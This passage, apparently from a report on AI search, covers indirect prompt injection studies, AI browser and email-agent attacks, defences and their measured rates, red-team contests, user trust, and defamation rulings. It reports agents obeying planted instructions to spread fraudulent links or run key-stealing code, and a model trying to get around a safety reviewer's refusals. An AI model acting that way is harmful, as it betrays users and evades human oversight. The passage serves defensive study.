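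| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| HTML code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Structured snapshot of the page as displayed | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| Full server response, including headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Small models followed the planted instructions most often, at a rate of 8.0% when the instructions were in plain text. Across all formats, they followed them in 4.2% of trials, compared with 0.6% for closed-weight models.

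The researchers think plain text is riskier because it removes the signs that an instruction was hidden, such as the code that makes it invisible. But failed trials may also explain some of the difference, since the HTML code and full responses were often too long for the model to process. Leaving out those trials would raise the rates for these two formats to about 1.4% and 0.3%, still well below the 3.9% for plain text. The snapshot is a fairer comparison because it rarely caused failures, and its rate was also much lower than that of plain text. This may be partly because a snapshot of the displayed page leaves out some hidden text.

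These percentages combine several steps of the chain. For instance, the plain text would not normally include an instruction placed in a header, so the model could not have obeyed it. The rate among instructions that the models read may therefore be higher than 3.9%. However, a summary full of random numbers would alert most users, so some of the successful injections would have done little harm.

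Models from the private companies pointed out the planted instruction in 25.1% of trials. In six trials, a model identified the instruction as malicious but followed it anyway, for example by switching to German while warning the user about the page.

In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) found that models followed planted instructions even less often in a test closer to AI search. They asked 13 recent models 44 questions on health, money, law and consumer technology, and replaced the first search result with a page that contained a hidden instruction to recommend a particular brand. The instruction worked in two of 572 attempts, or 0.3%. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash each followed it once, and the other 11 models never did.

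When the same hidden text presented the brand's merits as facts instead of giving a command, the rate rose to 2.4% on average and 18.2% for Gemini 3 Flash. Several fake sources that agreed with one another succeeded 24.8% of the time without any hidden command. A seller seeking a recommendation from a current model would therefore probably do better with false evidence than with a command.

Results can be very different with other models and tasks, so no single obedience rate applies to AI search as a whole. Chang and colleagues planted a text that told models to answer "Yes" to every question and claimed that all other information was false. Most of the 11 open models they tested obeyed almost every time they received it. Those models included several older ones, such as Vicuna. Versions trained to follow instructions were generally more vulnerable.

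### When the model controls a browser

In ordinary AI search, an attack succeeds only if the user believes the slanted answer, buys the product or clicks on the link, and the user may notice that something is wrong. An AI browser removes some of that protection because its model can open pages, fill in forms and press buttons on the user's behalf. If the user is logged in to an email account or a shop, an attacker may be able to use that access through a planted instruction.

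Indirect prompt injection also affects released products. In 2025, the browser company Brave reported it in Comet, Perplexity's AI browser. Brave later described screenshots containing instructions that were invisible to people but readable by the model. A browser that works from images can therefore be attacked too, even though it would not process a comment in the page's code.

Some public web pages already contain instructions meant to make AI agents send money. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* describes two examples found by the security company Forcepoint. One gave an AI agent step-by-step directions for a complete PayPal transaction, and the other tried to steer payments to a donation page. Forcepoint also found the same templates on several sites, which it took as a sign of organised tools, but neither it nor Google found a sophisticated, coordinated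 campaign. The two examples show attempts to steal through AI agents, but they don't show that any agent made a payment.

Chang and colleagues tested how agents respond to text planted in a mailbox instead of on the web. They gave agents built on the older model GPT-4o access to a large collection of real business emails and planted one message for each of ten common questions. The agents could search the mail, look up contacts, send messages and run code. When the planted message told a single agent to send a fraudulent link to all the user's contacts, the agent did so in 92% to 98% of runs, depending on how the researchers prepared the message.

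The same kind of agent was far less likely to run a program that would steal the user's access keys, doing so in only 2% to 4% of runs. The search retrieved the planted message every time, so the protection came from the model's refusal to follow it. Much of the gap is probably because sending emails is a normal part of an assistant's work, while running an unfamiliar program looks dangerous.

Most of this caution disappeared when the researchers divided the work among several agents, and GPT-4o executed the program in 72% to 80% of runs. The researchers suggest that the agent responsible for running code received only a request from another agent, without the original email or the user's question, so nothing in its input showed that the request came from a stranger.

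## Defences against planted instructions and how they are tested

A service can try to stop a planted instruction before the page containing it enters the context, while the model reads it, or when the model tries to act on it. Every defence misses some attacks. Most also cause problems when there is no attack, such as discarding a useful page or asking the user an extra question.

### Keeping suspect pages out

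If a suspect page never enters the context, the model can't obey it. SearchInject, a filter that Zhou and colleagues described in November 2026, works on a search system's ranked results. It takes the 100 best matches for a query and gives each one a risk score. Starting at the top, it skips any page whose score is above a threshold and stops when it has accepted ten. The score is:

s = σ(b + β₁r + β₂a + β₃i + β₄ar + β₅ir)

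- r is the page's relevance to the query, according to the search system.
- a measures signs of search manipulation, such as repeated words, a title full of query terms or text copied from another page.
- i is the likelihood that the page contains an instruction, judged from its words and short strings of characters.
- ar and ir are products, which let the weight of the other two signals depend on how relevant the page is.
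- b and the βs are weights learned from examples, and σ converts the total to a number between 0 and 1.

The researchers used 154 queries to choose the threshold, aiming to catch as many planted pages as possible while withholding no more than 0.5% of clean candidates. This threshold, about 0.974, caught 80.4% of the planted pages and withheld 0.498% of the clean ones.

They then froze the filter and tested it on 300 queries that had played no part in its development. For each query they built four planted pages, each with a different trick for ranking well, which gave 1,200 cases. Exposure is the share of cases in which the planted page is among the ten that enter the context. With BM25, a standard method of ranking by keywords, exposure fell from 0.94 to 0.16:

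| How the planted page tries to rank well | Exposure without the filter | Exposure with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats the query's main words in the title and first sentence | 100% | 8.3% |
| Puts the query's words in the page's metadata | 100% | 12.3% |
| Copies most of a relevant abstract | 76.3% | 19.7% |
| Opens with a summary written for the query | 100% | 23.0% |
| All four | 94.1% | 15.8% |

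Two other ranking methods gave similar reductions. A conservative 95% confidence interval for the drop with BM25 is 63 to 94 percentage points.

On the test queries, the filter withheld between 0.59% and 0.65% of clean candidates, slightly over the limit. It lowered a standard measure of ranking quality, which runs from 0 to 1, by less than 0.002. Using only the signs of manipulation reduced exposure about as much as the full filter did but lowered ranking quality by 0.11, probably because honest pages also repeat words about their subject. Using only the instruction signal left exposure at 42%. These versions withheld different shares of clean pages, so the comparison doesn't show whether the two product terms helped.

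In the follow-up test, the filter removed 83 of the 104 planted pages, but the two small models had not clearly obeyed any of the 104. The experiment therefore shows that the filter reduces exposure to planted pages, but not how many successful attacks it would prevent. In the invented herbicide example, a sixfold fall in exposure would lower the overall chance of harm from 0.28% to about 0.05%, if the pages that got through were no more effective than those removed.

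The test was also easier for the filter than a real attack would be. The categories of planted instruction were new, but all four ranking tricks had appeared during development, and nobody rewrote a page after seeing the filter reject it. Instructions that resembled ordinary questions were the hardest to catch, and with one ranking method, half of the pages containing one such type still got through. A herbicide seller who added one calm sentence to a genuine product page would probably be harder to catch than most cases in the test. However, a real search engine could use a publisher's reputation and incoming links, which a collection of scientific abstracts does not have.

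### Marking where a page begins and ends

When a service adds a page to the context, it can tell the model which text came from outside. The system prompt might state that everything between two markers is material to report on and never instructions to follow. Software has to remove any copies of the markers from the page first, or an attacker could fake the end of the page and write what looks like a message from the user. Software can also alter the page's text, for instance by putting an unusual character between all the words, to mark every part of it as outside text.

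The way software extracts a page also affects how often models obey planted instructions. The models that Khodayari and colleagues tested obeyed fewer of them when given a structured snapshot of the page instead of plain text.

Marking retrieved text as untrusted barely reduces accuracy on ordinary queries. Zhou and colleagues tested a prompt that did this on 90 such queries with no attack. One model's correct answers fell from 36 to 34, and the other's stayed at 47. The benefit is harder to measure, since these models had not clearly obeyed the planted text under the normal prompt either. The main weakness of marking is that it works only as well as the model has learned to act on the markers.

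### Training models to rank instructions

Developers train models to follow an instruction hierarchy, which ranks the sources of text in the context by authority. The operator's instructions come first and the user's second. Text from a web page has no authority, although the model can still use it as evidence. If the lawn service's operator requires safety warnings and the user asks to leave them out, the model should still give them. If a web page contains an instruction to recommend one brand, the model should ignore it.

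The model learns this order from examples of such conflicts. Zhou and colleagues cite two published methods. StruQ puts the request and the outside text in separate parts of a fixed format and trains the model to follow only the request. SecAlign shows the model two responses to the same text containing a planted instruction and trains it to prefer the response that ignores the instruction.

OpenAI now generates many of its training examples automatically. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model that learns to find prompt injection attacks through self-play, in which models improve by competing with each other. The company then trains its products to resist the attacks GPT-Red finds. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks, up from 96.23% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Failures therefore fell from about one attack in 27 to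 one in 480.

The test used GPT-Red's attacks too, so it may overstate how well Astra would resist an attacker with different methods. Training also offers little protection against deliberately false claims on a page, which Chen and colleagues found more effective than commands against recent models.

### Detectors before and after the answer

An input detector checks a page for instructions before the model reads it. When Zhou and colleagues ran SearchInject's instruction detector on its own, it caught 75.4% of planted instructions of new kinds and wrongly flagged 0.076% of clean pages in calibration.

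Even this low false-alarm rate can be a problem when attacks are rare. Khodayari and colleagues found planted instructions on about eight pages per million. Among a million such pages, the detector would catch about six of the eight and flag about 760 clean ones, so more than 99% of the pages it flagged would be harmless. That share would be lower if attacks are more common among pages that rank well for profitable queries, as they may be.

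The errors are also unlikely to be random. A news article that quotes a prompt injection looks much like an attack. Qian, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Manifest-Assisted Retrieval in Artificial Intelligence Search*, cite evidence that defences learn such surface features, and they recommend testing for false alarms directly. Removing only the suspicious passage and keeping the rest of the page can make a false alarm less harmful.

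An output detector checks the answer instead. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Unsafe LLM-Based Search*, built one for malicious links. They cite a developer who lost about $2,500 in November 2024 after using code from ChatGPT search that led to a fake website. They chose 100 malicious sites, wrote queries that matched them and sent the queries to seven AI search services. In 34% of the responses, the answer itself cited a malicious site without a warning. Because the queries were chosen to find such sites, this rate does not apply to ordinary searches.

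One defence is an AI agent with two tools, one that checks links and one that rewrites the answer. It dealt with 78.3% of the responses that cited a malicious site without a warning, but lost about 10.7% of the available information. The agent looks for dangerous websites, not for signs that the model followed a planted instruction, so it would pass an answer that such an instruction had slanted towards a legal but useless herbicide. A claim checker could miss that answer too.

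### Restricting links and actions

A service can also limit the damage from planted instructions that succeed. In plain AI search, a link is one of the few ways private data can leak, as in the Bing demonstration that extracted a user's name. The service could refuse to show any link that did not appear in the search results, or warn the user what data a link would send.

Lang (2026) reports in *OpenAI Reveals How ChatGPT Now Fights Prompt Injection Attacks* that OpenAI calls its link defence Safe Url and now sees prompt injection as similar to the social engineering that con artists use on employees. A company that expects some employees to be fooled doesn't let one person make a large payment alone, and the same reasoning applies to a model.

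For agents that can buy things or send messages, a common restriction is to ask the user first. OpenAI tested a confirmation policy, which tells the model when to stop and get approval, in simulated workplace applications. The table gives the share of tests with each unintended result:

| Result | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
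|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any unintended outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data sent where it should not go | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |

The policy helped the less careful model much more. These tests used ambiguous requests and confusing permissions, so they are only indirect evidence about planted instructions. The policy is also an instruction, and a model that has obeyed a planted instruction might not follow it. Software that blocks every payment until the user presses a button would limit the model more firmly, though people who approve many actions may stop reading what they approve.

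A second model can approve actions instead of the user. In OpenAI's coding agent Codex, a feature called Auto-review checks certain commands before they run. OpenAI tested what models did after Auto-review refused a command. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs, mostly by attempting something similar, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

### Separating the part that reads from the part that acts

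The most thorough defence keeps web text away from the model that decides what to do. Suppose a user asks an agent to find the cheapest crabgrass herbicide and put it in a shopping basket. A planning model sees only that request and writes the steps: search, collect prices, compare them, add the cheapest product. A second model reads the pages but has no tools and can only fill in a form with a product name, a price and an address. Ordinary software carries those values to the next step. A planted instruction can still make the second model enter a false price, but it can't add a step such as opening the user's email.

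Dividing the work between several agents is not enough to stop planted instructions, and it made Chang and colleagues' agents more dangerous. The part of the system that acts has to receive data, not instructions, from the part that reads.

Qian and colleagues tested a simple version of this idea with llms.txt, a file in which a site's owner gives AI systems an overview of the site and a list of links. They wrote 24 tasks across eight sites and gave a model the same ordinary evidence with either an attacker's whole file or only the links from it. The model adopted the attacker's target in 21 of the 24 answers when it saw the whole file and clearly did so in none when it saw only the links, with one unclear answer in each case. Keeping only the links also removes any useful description an honest owner has written.

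This was a small test, and the researchers gave the file to the model instead of letting a search find it. The present risk from these files is probably low. Qian and colleagues cite a web traffic study in which 97% of domains with such a file received no requests for it in May 2026.

Separation works badly when the next step depends on what a page says, for instance when a user asks an agent to follow installation instructions. It also does less for AI search than for agents, because AI search produces a written answer that has to draw on the page's text. A planner can stop a page from triggering a payment, but it can't ensure that a summary of the page is accurate.

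### Fixed tests and attackers who adapt

The simplest way to test a defence is with a fixed benchmark, which uses the same tasks and attacks for every model. One example is AgentDojo, for which Qian and colleagues list results from an older model, GPT-4o, on 629 cases. GPT-4o completed 69.0% of the users' tasks without an attack and 50.0% under attack, and it did what the attacker wanted in 57.7% of cases. A benchmark needs to report both task completion and attack success, because a system that refused to read any web page would have an attack success rate of zero but be useless.

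A model may also do what an attacker wants for other reasons. Qian and colleagues therefore recommend comparing each planted page with a twin that has the same facts and layout but no instruction:

effect of the instruction = P(attacker's goal | page with the instruction) − P(attacker's goal | twin without it)

Suppose a model recommends the seller's herbicide in 30% of answers when the page has a hidden command and in 25% when it doesn't. The attack success rate would be 30%, but the command would account for only 5 percentage points of it.

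Fixed benchmarks are cheap and allow fair comparisons, but they become less informative as developers train models against similar attacks. OpenAI dropped two of its own prompt injection tests because recent models already scored close to the maximum. The security company Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data, according to its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*.

A real attacker can study a defence, see which attacks fail and try others. Such adaptive attacks have broken most of the published defences that researchers have tried them on, including several that had stopped nearly every attack in a fixed test. Researchers have not yet tested SearchInject against adaptive attacks, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that fixed attacks can overstate protection.

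Developers now use automated attackers such as GPT-Red and also pay people to attack their models. Kahn (2026) reported in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that Gray Swan was offering $300,000 in prizes for attacks on leading companies' models. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), who include staff of Gray Swan, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and two government institutes, described an earlier public competition on indirect prompt injection.

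In Gray Swan's contest round of 16 to 27 November 2026, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to break models, and 2.8% of the attempts succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Only about a quarter of the participants broke any model. Gray Swan's contests collect both prompt injections and jailbreaks, in which users try to get forbidden help from a model, so the 2.8% is not the success rate of instructions planted in web pages.

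### One attempt or many

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attack has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). At a success rate of 0.1%, the chance is about 10%. A defence that stops 99% of attacks can therefore still fail against an attacker who can keep trying.

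Real attack attempts are not independent. VentureBeat reported results from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a document that describes the model's safety tests. In one test, the model operated a computer through its graphical interface without safeguards. A single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. If attempts were independent and each had a 17.8% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would pass 78.6% after eight attempts. Attacks probably succeeded quickly in some scenarios and almost always failed in others.

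Anthropic's additional safeguards lowered the figure for 200 attempts to 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, the same model withstood all 200 attempts without safeguards. An attack success rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the task, the number of attempts and the safeguards in use.

Someone who plants text in a web page usually can't see the model's response and immediately revise the attack. But they can publish many versions, and each time a user's search retrieves one, it counts as another attempt. The success rate for a single attempt is the better measure of the risk to a person asking one question, while the success rate over many attempts measures the attacker's chance of succeeding against at least one user.

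### Figures in the system cards

The largest set of recent figures comes from OpenAI's tests with GPT-Red, which cover indirect attacks on agents. They give the average rate for a single attack:

| Model | Date of the figures | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | August 2026 | 3.77% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | August 2026 | 2.94% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 0.21% |
| GPT-6 Sol | October 2026 | 2.87% |
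| GPT-6 Luna | October 2026 | 4.20% |

The August figures come from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, which notes that they do not measure the probability of a breach in a real product. The October figures are calculated from the scores in 鲍's article on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*. According to that article, paying ChatGPT subscribers got GPT-6 Sol, while users of the free and cheapest plans got GPT-6 Luna. On these figures, Luna followed planted instructions about 20 times as often as Astra, and somewhat more often than its own predecessor. The test may have become harder between August and October, which would make the comparison with Luna's predecessor unfair.

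GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol each resisted 99.99% of direct attacks, and GPT-6 Luna resisted 99.79%. Models sometimes wrongly treated obstacles in OpenAI's tests as prompt injections. In a real product, the same error could lead a model to ignore a legitimate warning.

OpenAI also reports an outside test of GPT-6 Astra, using 1,810 attacks that Gray Swan selected from its contests. The attacks were designed to make agents steal or destroy data, compromise a system or make unauthorised payments. In an estimated 8.5% of scenarios, at least one of 15 attempts succeeded against Astra with its safeguards on, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the attempts were independent, Astra's failure rate would be about 0.6% per attempt, nearly three times the rate in OpenAI's internal test. The contests were held by April, months before Astra's release, so contestants could not adapt their attacks to it.

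Anthropic's June 2026 system card covers Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a Gray Swan benchmark for prompt injection. According to Digital Applied (2026), adaptive attacks on coding tasks, with 200 attempts per scenario, succeeded 0.41% of the time, compared with 2.09% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.8. The 0.41% appears to be a share of attempts. If so, the share of scenarios with at least one success would be higher.

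Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* is less favourable, concluding that Mythos 5 and its safeguards were less effective at blocking prompt injection. Both accounts may be right, since Anthropic says the model scored between two earlier models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, on coding and computer-use tests.

Both companies have since released newer models. The figures also come mostly from agents that write code or operate a computer, so they don't measure how often an ordinary search answer will follow a planted instruction. Chen and colleagues' rate of 0.3% for hidden commands to recommend a brand is closer to ordinary search.

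### Whether the problem can be solved

OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection, like online scams, was unlikely ever to be fully solved. According to Lang, the company said three months later that sophisticated attacks succeeded about half the time before they triggered its countermeasures. That rate is far higher than those in its system cards, probably because the cards average over many automated attacks, while the 50% figure is for the most elaborate ones.

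The models have improved a great deal since then, but training can only make them less likely to mistake a page's text for an instruction. Software outside the model can enforce a narrow rule more reliably, such as requiring the user's approval for every payment. It can't enforce fairness in a summary this way, because it can't tell from the text alone whether a model praised a herbicide because of the evidence or because of an instruction planted in a page.

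## How users, markets and courts judge AI search

### The telescope error and Alphabet's share price

Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion in market value on 8 February 2023, the day Reuters reported a false statement in an advertisement for the Bard chatbot. In the advertisement, Bard listed discoveries by the James Webb Space Telescope that might interest a nine-year-old, and wrongly included the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. A telescope in Chile had taken those in 2004. NASA had announced in September 2022 that Webb had taken its own first direct image of such a planet, which Bard may have mistaken for the first by any telescope.

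The shares closed almost 8% lower, but investors had other news besides the error. Microsoft had presented its new Bing the day before, and Google gave few details of a competing product at its Paris event that day. Because a share price reflects what investors expect a company to earn, the fall is probably a better measure of their fear that Google would lose search users than of how often Bard was wrong.

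Microsoft's demonstration contained more errors than Google's advertisement, including the invented figures for Gap, but nobody publicised them until the following week. Finding the Gap errors meant checking Bing's figures against the company's report, whereas an astronomer could spot Bard's mistake just by reading the sentence.

The telescope error showed that Bard could state a falsehood confidently and that Google's staff had missed it in an answer they chose to advertise. It could not show how often Bard was wrong, because a fairly reliable product and a poor one can both make one public mistake. If a company publishes ten sample answers, the chance that at least one is wrong is about 10% with an error rate of 1%, and about 65% with an error rate of 10%.

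### Whether people notice a wrong answer

In experiments, people often accept wrong answers from AI search. Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, randomly assigned people to research and compare products with either a conventional search engine or a search tool that used a language model. People with the AI tool finished faster, made fewer but more complex queries and were more satisfied. Their decisions were about as accurate as the other group's when the tool's information was right, but many of them still relied on it when it was wrong.

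Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) found a similar pattern in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, in which 80 crowdworkers judged whether claims were true. Those who read a language model's explanation worked faster than those who used a search engine and were about as accurate overall, but they relied on the explanation too much when it was wrong. Showing people the model's arguments for and against each claim reduced this overreliance but did not make them significantly more accurate than those who used a search engine.

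A user who accepts every answer is exactly as accurate as the service, which may be good enough for film trivia. However, the user has no way to tell the wrong answers from the right ones.

A warning can help if it marks the specific information to doubt. In another part of their study, Spatharioti and colleagues used colour to mark information that was more likely to be wrong, and people spotted substantially more of the errors.

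### How citations change trust

People trust AI search answers more when the answers include references, even if those references are incorrect or invented. Li and Aral (2025) found this in *Human Trust in AI Search*, a large randomised experiment with a sample chosen to represent the US population. On average, participants trusted AI search less than traditional search.

Li and Aral also found that highlighting the model's confidence made people less willing to trust and share an answer, whether that confidence was high or low. The coloured warnings in the shopping experiment worked better, perhaps because they marked the specific facts users needed to decide. Positive feedback from other users raised trust and negative feedback lowered it. Participants who trusted AI search more spent less time evaluating its results.

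In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) had 308 people answer factual questions with a model's help. People relied less on the model's incorrect answers when it provided sources. This result is compatible with Li and Aral's, because Kim and colleagues measured reliance on wrong answers to particular questions, while Li and Aral measured how much people trusted an answer and would share it. Whether a link protects people or falsely reassures them can depend on whether they open it.

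In the audit of health questions, overviews with links were no more accurate than those without. A human writer who cites a source risks embarrassment if a reader checks it, so readers have some reason to take the citation as a sign that the writer did some work. A language model can attach a link without doing that work.

Xu and colleagues cite a controlled experiment in which reading AI summaries on mock search pages shifted people's attitudes and their support for policies. They also point out that many users may not realise that a machine wrote the summary.

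### What happens to clicks

AI Overviews lead people to open fewer other pages. Xu and colleagues cite a randomised field experiment by Agarwal and Sen in which overviews cut clicks to ordinary results by 38% and raised the number of searches without a click by 33%. Users did not report being more satisfied.

Both figures are relative changes. If nobody clicks more than once per search, they imply that about 54 of every 100 searches would have ended without a click if there were no overviews, and that overviews raised this to about 71. These numbers are calculated, not taken from the experiment, but they suggest that many people were already settling for what they could read on the results page.

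People rarely click the links inside AI search summaries. The Pew Research Center (2025) analysed the browsing of 900 US adults and found that they clicked a link inside the summary in about 1% of visits to pages that had one. They clicked an ordinary result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary. Pew did not assign summaries at random, so some of that difference may come from the kinds of questions that produce them.

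Users who click fewer results have fewer chances to catch an error. A page that the overview cites may contain the same error, as the gardening blog does, so an ordinary result from a different site is more likely to contradict the overview. The field experiment found a large fall in clicks on ordinary results.

Many of the lost clicks would not have revealed an error, because the overview was right and the user had no further question. The flat satisfaction scores suggest that overviews did not make searching noticeably more pleasant, but they are hard to interpret because a user who believes a false answer may still be satisfied.

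### The case for starting with AI search

AI search can still be a better place to start than ordinary search, because people make mistakes with ordinary search too. In *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2024) asked people to search online while they judged whether news articles were true. Searching made them more likely to believe the false ones. The effect was concentrated among people whose searches returned low-quality results. In NPR's test of foreign propaganda, chatbots failed less often than ordinary search results did.

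An AI service also helps people who don't know the right search terms. In the shopping experiment, it saved people time without making their decisions worse, as long as its information was accurate.

The sensible amount of checking depends on what a mistake would cost. Checking an answer is worth the time if:

chance of an error × chance that the check catches it × cost of the error > cost of the check

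Suppose 9% of answers are wrong, as in the latest audit of trivia questions, and opening another page would catch half of the errors. A one-minute check then saves time on average if a mistake would waste more than about 22 minutes of the user's time.

This reasoning applies only to the person who reads the answer. When an overview contains a false accusation of fraud, the reader can avoid trouble by shopping elsewhere, but the accused company loses business. Several companies and individuals have therefore gone to court.

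### The Munich injunction

In January 2026, a search for a Munich publisher's online shop plus the German word for "scam" produced an AI Overview that began with "Yes". Google's autocomplete had suggested the extra word. The overview described the shop as known for dubious practices, listed features of the supposed scam, such as subscription traps, and advised readers what to do. A search six days later produced a similar answer.

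Munich Regional Court I (2026) found that the overviews had associated the publisher and a subsidiary with companies to which they had no connection. None of the pages Google linked to made that association. One of them, a law firm's warning about a different business, did not mention the publisher or the subsidiary.

The publishers' lawyers emailed a complaint to Google on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address and directed them to an online form, which they then used. A search on 10 February still produced a similar overview, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. Later overviews included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company.

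On 28 May, the court granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order issued before a full trial. Google may not repeat the listed claims and can be fined up to €250,000 for each violation. The publishers did not seek damages in this case. The court rejected two of their requests, one of them about a sentence that appeared in neither overview.

### Why the court treated the overview as Google's statement

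German law distinguishes between those who cause an infringement themselves and those who only contribute to it. Vetrugno explains in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* that courts have put conventional search engines in the second group. A search engine that merely lists links becomes liable only after someone notifies it of an obvious violation.

The Munich judges put Google in the first group. The overview answered the question in its own words and under its own headings, and included claims found in none of the linked pages. Google had also chosen to offer the feature and was the only party that could change how it worked.

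Google relied on a 2018 decision by Germany's Federal Court of Justice that search engines have no general duty to check the pages they list. That court had reasoned that people could not use the internet without search engines, and that search engine operators have no contact with the people who write those pages. The Munich judges replied that ordinary links already make the web usable, so people don't need overviews for that. They added that Google can compare an overview with the pages behind it without contacting anyone.

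Automatic claim checkers make the same comparison, and a good one would probably have caught the false link between the companies.

The judges also worried that the publishers might have nobody to hold responsible for a false claim that took some investigation to disprove. The publishers could not sue the linked sites over a connection those sites had never made, and Google might not be liable if it had to act only on obvious violations.

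Besides the invented connections, the court held Google responsible for other accusations that Google said came from online reviews, such as demanding payment from customers who had already paid. The court reasoned that the overview had reworded these accusations and that Google had not shown they were true. Reviews by unknown users were not enough to prove them. This part of the ruling could matter more to AI search than the rest, since almost every overview rewords what other people have written.

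Some of the wording, such as "dubious", expressed an opinion, which German law protects more strongly than a false statement of fact. The court gave that protection less weight here. It reasoned that the opinion was mainly the product of an algorithm in a commercial service rather than a person's conviction, and that it rested on a connection that did not exist.

The ruling doesn't settle whether Google is liable for a false overview that nobody has reported. The court said that a duty to check an overview might arise only once someone has pointed out a possible violation, but it did not have to decide this because the publishers had complained twice.

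### Why telling users to check did not help

Google argued that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. Munich Regional Court I accepted that this might be true but held that it did not excuse the statement. German courts already apply the same rule to newspapers. A publisher can be liable for a misleading headline even if the article inside corrects it, because some people read only the front page.

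The overview was complete in itself and contained no hint that it might be unreliable, so readers had little reason to look further. The judges also thought that Google's argument undercut the purpose of its product, because the feature would save users little work if they had to verify every overview by opening all the links.

Research on clicks supports the court on this point, since few people open the links. Li and Aral's results also suggest that the links themselves make people more likely to believe what they read.

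### Google's reply and the appeal

Google told The Decoder, which published *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026), that the great majority of overviews are accurate and that they reflect information already on the web. It also repeated that people can verify the answers. That reply is weak in this case because the central claim was not on any of the linked pages.

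On 12 June, Google said it would appeal (Foo, 2026, *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable*). The company said the case concerned "specific and narrow errors", not the basic way that overviews display web content (So, 2026, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*). The injunction covers only a short list of claims about two companies, but the court's reasoning would apply to many other overviews.

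The German judgment, LG München I (2026), is not final, but the publishers can enforce it in the meantime. Its official copy listed no appeal decision at the end of August. The court also declined to limit the injunction to Germany.

In September 2025, a Frankfurt court accepted that Google could in principle be liable for a false overview about a medical procedure, but it dismissed the case because the overview was not false when read as a whole, according to PPC Land. Vetrugno adds that a Hamburg court applied similar reasoning to a chatbot's invented claim, and that a Hamm court did so under unfair competition law. The Hamm court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice. The Hamm case is the more likely route to a national ruling, because under German law preliminary injunction cases cannot reach that court.

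### Defamation suits in the United States

American plaintiffs face a harder test. The main differences from the Munich case are:

| Question | Munich injunction | US defamation suits |
|---|---|---|
| What does the plaintiff want? | An order to stop | Usually money |
| Must the company be at fault? | No | Yes |
| Who has to prove whether a damaging claim is true? | Google | Usually the plaintiff |
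| Does a warning or a link protect the company? | Not in this case | Disputed |
| Does the law on platforms protect the company? | Not in this case | Undecided |

The degree of fault a plaintiff must prove in a defamation case depends on who is suing. A public figure must prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Courts developed that test for human authors and editors. A language model has no knowledge in the ordinary sense, and nobody at Google reads an overview before it appears. Plaintiffs therefore try to show that they told the company about the error and that it continued afterward.

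James Keene's suit over AI Overviews follows this approach. Keene, a former FBI operative whose story became the television series *Black Bird*, alleges that overviews in May 2025 said he was serving a life sentence for murdering three women. The series also features a suspected serial killer whom Keene befriended in prison, so Google's system may have confused the two. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), Keene says Google received several complaints and privately apologised for an unknown error. A federal judge in Illinois let part of the case proceed in September 2026. An amended complaint of 14 October alleges that an overview repeated the claim about a life sentence in June 2026 and that others made further false claims as late as September. These allegations have not yet been tested at trial.

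Google argued in January that its disclaimers meant ordinary users would not believe that an overview conveyed facts, according to *Google* (Mealey's, 2026). The judge declined to dismiss the case on that ground because the parties dispute whether a disclaimer appeared. The experiments only partly support Google's argument, since people trust AI search somewhat less than ordinary search but still act on its wrong answers.

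A disclaimer helped OpenAI in a Georgia case. In 2023, ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters faced accusations of embezzlement. The court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because the journalist had seen warnings about errors and quickly established that the claim was false. Only one sceptical person had received the claim, so the case is weak evidence of how courts would treat an overview that thousands of people might read.

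The solar company Wolf River Electric, which sued Google in March 2025, has stronger evidence that readers believed what they saw. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims* reports that customers cancelled contracts after reading in Google search results that the company had settled a lawsuit with Minnesota's attorney general. The company says no such lawsuit existed. If it can prove the cancellations, it will have a measurable loss, which many defamation plaintiffs lack.

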